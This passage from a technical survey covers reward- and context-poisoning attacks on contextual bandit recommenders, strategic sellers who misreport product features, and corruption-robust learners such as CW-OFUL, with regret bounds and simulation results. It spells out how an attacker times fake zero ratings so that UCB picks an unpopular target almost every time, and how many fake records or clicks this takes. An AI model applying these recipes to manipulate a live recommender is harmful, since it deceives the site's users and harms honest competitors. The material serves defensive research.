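One batch per rival is therefore enough for the whole run. If a rival has 346 genuine records with an average of 0.8 and the benchmark is 0.3, the attacker needs 577 fake records of zero. A second version of the attack spreads the records over small batches with pauses between them, because a burst of bad reviews could trigger a filter. Zeng and colleagues also extend the analysis to context-free Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy.

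In simulations with ten MovieLens films and a million records, both versions made UCB choose the least popular film 99.68% of the time. When the same fake records were inserted at random times, UCB chose that film only 0.02% of the time. The attacker therefore needs to know when UCB has tried each of the other films often enough, and what the current averages are. A review site may publish its review counts and average ratings, but a news site has no reason to publish its click data.

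Unpopular targets are harder to promote because a fake reward can't go below the bottom of the scale. With the simulation's settings ($\sigma=0.5$ and $\delta_0=0.2$), the benchmark is above zero only if the target's average reward is more than 0.3. If the target were an article with a 4% click-through rate and $\sigma$ stayed the same, $\delta_0$ would have to be below 0.027 to keep the benchmark above zero. The attacker would then have to wait for more than 19,000 genuine showings of each rival.

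The published theorem doesn't cover the simulation, because its condition on the lowest reward would require a target with an average reward of at least 5.7, and rewards in the simulation can't exceed 1. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition, which the attacker checks at the moment of injection, is enough.

The attack also assumes that the attacker can submit feedback on any arm at any time. Review sites often allow this, but they also let honest customers review places the site never recommended to them. Zeng and colleagues point out that these honest reviews dilute the fake ones. If they keep arriving at a steady rate, the number of fakes the attacker needs may grow linearly with time.

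A site like Yahoo's records only the response to the article it shows. Fake visitors can refuse to click on a rival article until its score falls below the target article's, but the site then stops showing them the rival, so they can't push its average down to the benchmark.

A steady stream of fake visitors could still work. Suppose the target has a 4% click-through rate and its rival 6%, and the fake visitors always click on the target and never on the rival. The target looks better than the rival once fake visitors make up about 2% of visits, or 20,000 in a million. The number of fake visits grows in proportion to total traffic, so the attack fails the usual standard, but the target's apparent click-through rate is about 6%, which would not look unusual. In the earlier example, with a target worth 0.2 and a rival worth 0.9, fake visitors would have to make up 41% of traffic.

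Zeng and colleagues do not cover linear learners and leave the extension to contextual bandits open. In the separate-parameter model, fake accounts would need features similar to those of the readers they are meant to affect. For example, LinUCB learns little about readers of politics from an account that looks like a sports fan's.

In the shared-parameter model, a fake record has the same effect on ridge regression as a genuine record with a false reward. The geometry that protects some arms should therefore still protect them when an attacker adds a sublinear number of fake records with bounded rewards.

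### Sellers who misdescribe their own products

A seller usually writes its own product's description, and in the shared-parameter model the learner may take the product's features from that description. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where every arm belongs to such a seller. Each seller wants its product chosen as often as possible. In each round, it knows its product's true feature vector but can report any vector. The learner uses the reports to choose a product, but the reward depends on the true features.

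Unlike the attackers so far, these sellers have no limit on how much they change the contexts, but each one controls only its own features and competes with others who can do the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore study Nash equilibria, in which no seller can gain by changing its strategy alone. With LinUCB, every seller in equilibrium makes its product look as attractive as possible in every round. All the products then look about equally good, and LinUCB's regret grows linearly. The same happens to Ding and colleagues' robust learner, whose guarantee assumes a limit on the total change to the contexts, and even to a learner that knows the true parameter vector.

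This is bad for the site, but no seller gets what an outside attacker wants, which is for one product to get nearly all of the choices. Five equally attractive products would each get about a fifth.

A false description can also hurt honest competitors. In the first worked example, the mixed article beat the sports article because its seller reported $(0.5,0.8)$ instead of $(0.5,0.5)$, which gave it an estimated click rate of 0.70. Suppose its true rate is 0.55, as its honest features predict. If LinUCB shows only this article for a long time, the regression fits the lower click rate mainly by reducing the weight on sport, and the sports article's estimate falls from 0.50 to about 0.34. In the separate-parameter model, articles have no feature vectors, so sellers have nothing to misreport.

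### Making honesty worthwhile

Since sellers respond to incentives, a site can deter them, which it can't do with an attacker who wants to cause damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a learner that permanently drops any arm whose rewards fall too far short of what its reports promised. If the learner knows the true parameters, it drops an arm after $n$ choices when

$$\text{total promised reward} > \text{total observed reward} + 2\sqrt{n\ln T}.$$

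The last term allows for low rewards that occur by chance. Over 10,000 rounds, a product with a claimed reward of 0.9 and an actual average of 0.5 can be chosen about 230 times before it is ruled out. If the claim is too high by 0.1, the product can be chosen about 3,700 times.

When the parameters are unknown, the learner, OptGTM, runs a separate regression for each seller's arm, using only that seller's reports and rewards. A seller who exaggerates in the same way every time gains little, because the regression estimates how those reports relate to rewards. OptGTM calculates the reward a seller's reports promised by adding up the pessimistic predictions it made each time it chose that arm. Recomputing them with the latest estimate would defeat the comparison with observed rewards, because least squares has already fitted that estimate to those rewards. Separate regressions also stop sellers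 from damaging one another's estimates or colluding to distort a shared one.

OptGTM never has to learn the true parameter vector. Its regret is about $d\sqrt{KT}$ when all sellers are honest, and a seller can gain at most about that many extra choices by lying. In any equilibrium, its regret is at most about $dK^2\sqrt{KT}$. With five sellers, five features and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 28,000 even when logarithmic factors are ignored, which is more than the largest possible regret of 10,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the factor $K^2$ is unnecessary.

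The guarantees also assume that no seller ever makes its product look worse than it is. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which the seller of a product that is best only half the time occasionally understates its value, so the learner can't distinguish that product from one that is always best.

In one simulation, five sellers adjusted their features over 20 periods of 10,000 rounds to win more choices. LinUCB had lower regret than OptGTM while the sellers were honest, but by the last period it did almost as badly as choosing at random. OptGTM's regret stayed roughly level. The sellers still misreported their features to OptGTM, but this had little effect on its choices.

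Visitors may also misreport their own contexts to get better recommendations. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025) studies this problem in the separate-parameter model and proposes a version of Thompson sampling that removes the incentive to lie, with regret of order $\log T$. Malware designed to promote a particular article serves a different goal from the user's, so removing the user's incentive to lie does not stop it.

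### Has anyone poisoned a deployed contextual bandit?

Garcelon and colleagues, Telikani and Gandomi, Zeng and colleagues, and Kleine Buening and colleagues all ran their experiments in simulation, in some cases with recorded ratings. None of them reports the poisoning of a contextual bandit in live use. Zeng and colleagues mention fake reviews and click fraud as motivation, but false feedback on a website isn't evidence that a contextual bandit learned to favour an attacker's target. Showing this would require the site's own records of contexts, choices and rewards, which outsiders rarely see.

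## How much corruption can a linear learner be built to withstand?

A site that can't keep attackers out can use a learner designed to tolerate corruption. The designer assumes a corruption budget $C$, which limits the total size of the attacker's changes, and tries to keep regret low under any attack within that budget. Ordinary LinUCB isn't designed this way, and corruption far below $\sqrt T$ can make its regret linear.

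### A larger bonus for a known budget

Ding and colleagues keep LinUCB and enlarge its bonus, so that the confidence set still contains the true parameter vector after false rewards have shifted the ridge estimate. In the norm that defines the set, the size of the shift is

$$\Big\|V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t}c_sx_s\Big\|_{V_t}\le\sum_{s<t}|c_s|\,\|x_s\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le \gamma_t C,\qquad \gamma_t=\Big(\sum_{s<t}\|x_s\|^2_{V_s^{-1}}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

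The factor $\gamma_t$ grows only like $\sqrt{d\log t}$. If the learner uses the radius $\beta_t+\gamma_tC$ instead of $\beta_t$, its confidence set again contains the true parameter with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The usual analysis of LinUCB then applies. The chosen arm's score is at least the best arm's score, which is at least the best arm's true reward, so the learner loses at most twice the chosen arm's bonus in each round. Adding up the bonuses gives a regret bound of order $d(C+1)\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is called multiplicative because the factor $C+1$ multiplies the ordinary regret of $d\sqrt T$.

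With ten features, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, $\gamma_T$ is about 15, so the attack adds about 15,000 to the radius. Even an arm that the learner has chosen a million times would have a bonus of about 15. That is far larger than any difference between rewards, so the learner would explore for the whole run.

Much of this is slack in the proof. Ding and colleagues require rewards to stay between 0 and 1, so each change is at most 1 and $\sum c_s^2\le\sum|c_s|\le C$. The squared norms $\|x_s\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$ add up to at most $d$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift is at most $\sqrt{dC}$, which is 100 in this example. Using this smaller radius, which Ding and colleagues don't do, gives a regret bound of about $d\sqrt{CT}$ instead of $dC\sqrt T$.

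### Guessing the budget

A site rarely knows an attacker's budget, so RobustBandit, also by Ding and colleagues, uses two layers. The bottom layer is LinUCB with the enlarged bonus. The top layer chooses which budget to assume from the list 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to the largest possible attack.

The top layer runs EXP3, a bandit algorithm for rewards that may change arbitrarily, with each budget on the list as an arm. EXP3 picks a budget, runs LinUCB with it for an epoch of $H$ rounds, and uses the rewards collected to evaluate that budget. LinUCB then restarts and discards all data from earlier epochs, including the false data.

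Short epochs give the top layer more chances to learn, but LinUCB has to start over more often. With $H$ about $d\sqrt T$, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt d\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4}+d^{3/2}\,C\,T^{1/4}.$$

For ten features and a million rounds, the first term is $100{,}000\times(C+1)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed a million, so the bound is uninformative once the attacker's corruption budget $C$ reaches 9.

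Ding and colleagues tested RobustBandit for a million rounds with 20 arms, ten features and an attack budget of 100, on simulated data and on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. One attack used the noise rule, and the other pushed rewards just below those of the worst arm. RobustBandit had lower regret than LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and a greedy learner in every case.

The top layer may not have learned much. The paper's formula gives epochs of about 22,000 rounds, which leaves about 45 epochs for testing 28 candidate budgets. A variant that never restarts and picks a new budget every round did even better, although it has no guarantee. The improvement may therefore come more from the extra exploration that a large assumed budget causes than from the restarts.

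### Robust Phase Elimination

If a learner has chosen one arm $n$ times and an attacker has changed that arm's rewards by a total of $C$, the arm's average reward is off by at most $C/n$. LinUCB's enlarged bonus allows for an error of at least $C/\sqrt n$, which is far more than necessary. Summed over $T$ rounds, allowances of $C/\sqrt n$ add about $C\sqrt T$ to the regret, while errors of $C/n$ add only about $C\log T$. A learner whose allowance shrinks like $C/n$ can therefore have additive regret, in which the corruption adds a separate term.

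Robust Phase Elimination, from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, does this for a fixed set of arms. In each epoch it picks a small group of arms whose feature vectors cover every direction well, and plays each one at least a minimum number of times. It averages each arm's rewards, fits a parameter vector to the averages, and drops the arms that look clearly worse than the best. The threshold for dropping arms includes an allowance proportional to $C$ divided by the epoch's length.

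Each epoch is about twice as long as the one before. Tampering can let arms that are worse than the best by about $C/m$ survive an epoch of length $m$. Playing them throughout the next epoch, about $2m$ rounds, can add a multiple of $C$ to the regret. There are about $\log T$ epochs, and the full bound is of order $\sqrt{dT}+d^{3/2}C$, up to logarithms.

When the budget is unknown, the algorithm assumes a large one at first and a smaller one in later, longer epochs. An attacker can eventually exceed the assumed budget and make the learner drop the best arm. By then the epoch length is at least proportional to $T/C$, so the remaining arms are worse by at most about $C^2/T$, which adds up to $C^2$ over the run. But the constants are so large that, with ten features and a million rounds, the theorem's condition allows a total corruption of only about 0.1.

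The method needs to choose the same feature vector many times, so it can't be used on a news site whose articles and visitors change from one round to the next.

### Does variety in the contexts protect the learner?

The same paper shows that a greedy learner, which never explores on purpose, can withstand corruption when the contexts are diverse enough. Each arm's feature vector must contain some random variation, and the vectors of the arms the learner chooses must still vary in every direction. $\lambda_0$ measures how much they vary in the direction where they vary least.

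After $t$ rounds, the learner then has data worth at least about $\lambda_0t$ in every direction, so an attacker who has spent $C$ can shift its estimate by at most about $C/(\lambda_0t)$. Summing over the run gives a regret of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_0}\big(\sqrt{dT}+C\big),$$

again up to logarithms. The learner doesn't need to know $C$.

In a simulation with 25 arms and 5,000 rounds, an attacker with a budget of 50 reversed the sign of the rewards. Regret was still growing linearly at the end when the contexts had no random variation, but had nearly levelled off when they had a lot. In a MovieLens test that offered 30 randomly drawn films in each round, the greedy learner, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from the attacks, though stronger attacks might have succeeded, according to the paper.

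Ding and colleagues object that the condition rarely holds, because a learner sees rewards only for the arms it picks, and those arms resemble one another. The theorem already accounts for this selection, since $\lambda_0$ describes the chosen arms. But the objection still applies to real data, where $\lambda_0$ may be tiny or zero. In the separate-parameter model, $\lambda_0$ is always zero if there are at least two arms, because an arm's features carry no information about the other arms' parameters.

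### Giving unfamiliar contexts less weight

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, obtain an additive bound without fixed arms or diverse contexts. Their learner, CW-OFUL, is LinUCB with weighted ridge regression. When it chooses an arm with features $x_t$, it gives the record the weight

$$w_t=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}}\Big\},\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}w_sx_sx_s^\top .$$

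The norm in the denominator is large when the learner has little data on similar arms, so unfamiliar contexts get small weights. Without this weighting, a single false reward would move the estimate most in those contexts.

In the first worked example, the sports article had received two clicks in three showings, and erasing its next click changed LinUCB's estimate from 0.6 to 0.4. With $\alpha=0.1$ and full weight for the earlier records, the new record gets a weight of 0.2. The estimate is then 0.52 if the site records the click and 0.48 if the attacker erases it. The attacker now changes the estimate by less than 0.05 instead of 0.2, but an honest click also has less effect on it.

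The weights limit the total effect of the attack:

$$\sum_{s<t}|c_s|\,w_s\|x_s\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le\alpha C .$$

If $\alpha = \sqrt d/C$, the right side is $\sqrt d$, which is about as much as the confidence set already allows for noise, so the radius no longer grows with $C$.

The learner pays for this by learning slowly from unfamiliar contexts. In the rounds with reduced weights, the definition of the weight gives $\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}=w_t\|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}/\alpha$. The quantities $w_t\|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$ add up to about $d\log T$ at most, so the norms in these rounds add up to about $d/\alpha=\sqrt d\,C$. Multiplying by the radius, about $\sqrt d$, gives $dC$. The rounds with full weight contribute the usual $d\sqrt T$, so the regret is of order

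$$d\sqrt T+dC .$$

If we ignore logarithms and data on other arms, the bonus for an arm the learner has chosen $n$ times now falls roughly as $4C/n$ until the records reach full weight. The largest possible error in an average has the same form.

The weights depend only on contexts, so the learner limits the influence of any record, true or false, without trying to detect false rewards.

| Learner | Needs to know $C$? | Order of regret | Value for $d=10$, $T=1{,}000{,}000$, $C=1{,}000$ |
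|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB with enlarged bonus | yes | $d\sqrt T+dC\sqrt T$ | 10,010,000 |
| The same with the smaller radius | yes | $d\sqrt T+d\sqrt{CT}$ | 326,000 |
| RobustBandit | no | $\sqrt d(C+1)T^{3/4}+d^{3/2}CT^{1/4}$ | 101,000,000 |
| Robust Phase Elimination | yes | $\sqrt{dT}+d^{3/2}C$ | 35,000 |
| Robust Phase Elimination | no | $\sqrt{dT}+d^{3/2}C+C^2$ | 1,035,000 |
| CW-OFUL | yes | $d\sqrt T+dC$ | 20,000 |

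Values above a million are vacuous because no learner can lose more than that. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, which could raise the smaller values tenfold or more, so the ranking is more reliable than the values themselves.

Weighting alone does not guarantee an additive bound. The earlier method in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) also uses weights, but He and colleagues list its regret as $dC^2\sqrt T$ when the corruption budget is unknown.

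Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, extend the additive bound to rewards with occasional extreme values, such as the amounts customers spend. Their learner reduces the influence of rewards far from its prediction, and its computation per round doesn't grow over time. The bound matches that of He and colleagues when the noise has finite variance. With heavier tails, the corruption term also grows with $T$. For example, if the noise has finite moments only up to order 1.5, a million rounds multiply the term by ten.

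Di and Gu prove the rate $d\sqrt T+dC$ for a fixed set of arms when the true parameter vector may change adversarially from round to round. Their method isn't practical for infinite or very large sets of arms, because it has to consider a number of arms exponential in $d$.

### What no learner can do

No learner can improve on $d\sqrt T+dC$ by more than logarithmic factors against a strong adversary, who sees the choice before changing the reward. A small example shows where $dC$ comes from. Suppose there are ten orthogonal arms, one worth 1 and the others worth 0, and the attacker has a budget of 1,000. The attacker changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner chooses the good arm, so the learner sees only zeros until it has chosen that arm more than 1,000 times. If it doesn't know which arm is good, it chooses the other arms at least 4,500 times on average, even if it knows the budget and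 the attacker's plan.

A weak adversary, who commits to a change before the learner chooses an arm, needs a larger budget to do this. The planned change counts against the budget in every round, so a budget of 1,000 lasts for only 1,000 rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible corruption term against this adversary, for a fixed set of arms, is $\sqrt d\,C_\infty$, where $C_\infty$ is the sum of the largest planned change in each round.

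Their learner is a version of phase elimination that draws each arm at random from a fixed distribution during an epoch, instead of choosing it a set number of times. The randomness is essential because the gap between the strong and weak measures disappears for deterministic learners, so their worst-case corruption term is always at least of order $dC_\infty$. Liu and colleagues left open whether $\sqrt d\,C_\infty$ is also possible when the arms' features change from round to round.

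| | Budget known | Budget unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversary | $d\sqrt T+dC$ is the best possible | a learner with worst-case clean regret $R$ can suffer linear regret at a budget of order $R/d$ |
| Weak adversary, fixed arms | $d\sqrt T+\sqrt d\,C_\infty$ is the best possible | the same, up to a logarithm |

Clean regret is regret when nobody attacks. The entry for a strong adversary and an unknown budget comes from a theorem by He and colleagues, which extends the two-arm lower bound in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* to any number of features. A learner with clean regret near the minimum of $d\sqrt T$ can therefore fail once the attacker's budget reaches about $\sqrt T$.

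CW-OFUL reaches this limit. The designer guesses the total corruption, $\bar C$, and uses that guess to set the weights. If the true corruption is at most $\bar C$, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$. If it is larger, there is no useful guarantee. Setting $\bar C=\sqrt T$ only doubles the regret bound for the case without corruption, and over a million rounds it protects against a total corruption of up to 1,000.

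Against a weak adversary, a general conversion method lets a learner operate without knowing the corruption budget, but increases the regret bound by a factor of about $\log T$. He et al. noted that combining this method with CW-OFUL gives a bound of $d\sqrt T+dC_\infty$. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) later gave a bound of $d\sqrt T+d^{3/2}C_\infty$ for an unknown budget when each round's contexts depend on the previous round's.

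Many guarantees still assume a known corruption budget. For example, *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) designs robust learners that also treat arms fairly, but leaves unknown budgets to future work.

### What protection costs when nobody attacks

These guarantees seem to conflict with the earlier result that an attacker can steer every no-regret learner towards an attackable target at sublinear attack cost. CW-OFUL has sublinear regret under any known corruption budget that grows more slowly than $T$, yet the earlier result implies that some attack of sublinear cost can steer it towards such a target.

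The two results are consistent because the designer chooses the corruption budget $\bar C$ before the attacker acts. A learner tuned to $\bar C$ has clean regret of up to about $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$. The oracle attack needs a budget of about the learner's clean regret divided by the attackability index, which may exceed $\bar C$ but is still sublinear in $T$. A learner can be built to withstand any given sublinear budget, but a larger sublinear budget will defeat that learner.

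| Assumed budget $\bar C$ | Bound on clean regret | Bound on the oracle attack's cost, index 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 550,000 |
| 50,000 | 510,000 | 2,550,000 |

The table is for ten features and a million rounds, and it omits constants and logarithms. A site that protects itself against a corruption of 50,000 could lose half of all possible reward even if no one attacks it. The last column shows an amount of corruption that is enough for an attack, though a smaller amount may also be enough.

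A regret guarantee also doesn't determine which arm the learner chooses. Suppose the best article has a click-through rate of 6% and the target has 4%. If the learner shows the target in every one of a million rounds, the site loses 20,000 clicks, which equals the regret bound for an assumed budget of 1,000. The guarantee therefore allows an attacker to make the learner choose the target every time when the target is nearly as good as the best arm. At 100 million rounds, the same budget gives a bound of 110,000, but showing the target every time would lose two million clicks, so the guarantee rules it out.

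### Learners trained against attackers

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, train a learner to withstand corruption instead of designing an algorithm that does. They start with a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, that predicts the best arm from the history of choices and rewards. It uses that history to adapt to a new bandit problem without changing its parameters.

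They then train the transformer on many problems at once, each with its own attacker. Each attacker learns how much to add to each arm's reward so that the transformer earns as little as possible, while the transformer learns to identify the best arm from the falsified history. The attackers have no target arm, and a penalty limits the size of their changes.

The linear test had ten arms and two features, and the attacks falsified a random 40% of the rewards. The table shows average regret over ten runs. In the last column, each learner faces attackers trained against its own kind of learner.

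| Learner | No attack | Random changes | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 3.51 | 5.21 | 35.22 |
| LinUCB with enlarged bonus, tuned | 2.94 | 5.12 | 35.36 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.35 | 6.62 | 71.42 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 3.89 | 5.33 | 2.49 |

The enlarged bonus made no difference against trained attacks. This doesn't contradict its theory, because an attacker who falsifies a fixed fraction of rewards causes total corruption that grows linearly with time, and no bound in this section is useful in that case. The learner with the enlarged bonus was the only robust linear learner that Sasnauskas and colleagues tested, and they did not include CW-OFUL.

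All the problems used the same ten feature vectors, and their parameter vectors came from one distribution, so the adversarially trained transformer could learn in advance which patterns of reward were plausible, an advantage LinUCB lacked. The transformer's average regret was lower under attack than without one, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. This may be because trained attackers tend to suppress the best arm, so the pattern of false rewards reveals which arm is best.

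An attacker who behaves differently could exploit such habits. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested this on bandits without features, using attackers that adapt to the learner's earlier choices. The regret of a transformer trained against fixed changes rose from 22.8 to 88.1. A transformer trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of only 37.1, but its regret without an attack was 21.3 instead of 13.8. Learned protection can thus also raise regret when nobody attacks, and it comes without a guarantee.

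### Protection against false contexts

Most of these learners have guarantees only against false rewards. Ding and colleagues prove that the enlarged bonus and RobustBandit also work against false contexts, with nearly the same bounds, but both attacks they tested falsified rewards.

Their proof uses the equivalence described earlier between moving a context and changing a reward. Because parameter vectors have length at most 1, the equivalent reward change is no larger than the distance the context moved, so the enlarged radius covers it.

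The same step should work for CW-OFUL, whose analysis allows the arms' features to change in every round. Its regret would then be of order $d\sqrt T+dC$ under false contexts too, much better than the published multiplicative bound. He and colleagues don't discuss false contexts, so this bound comes from combining the two proofs and is not a published result.

The separate-parameter model has $Kd$ features instead of $d$ when written in shared-parameter form. With ten arms, ten features, a million rounds and a corruption budget of 1,000, this raises the regret bound for CW-OFUL from 20,000 to 200,000.

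False contexts also cause damage that no change to the regression can prevent. Even a learner that knows the true parameters will choose the wrong arm if it receives a false description of the user. Ding and colleagues account for this with an extra term of $C$ in the regret. If an attacker controls one user's context, a robust learner can keep the false records from corrupting recommendations for everyone else. But to protect that user's own visits, the site has to check whether the features it receives are true.
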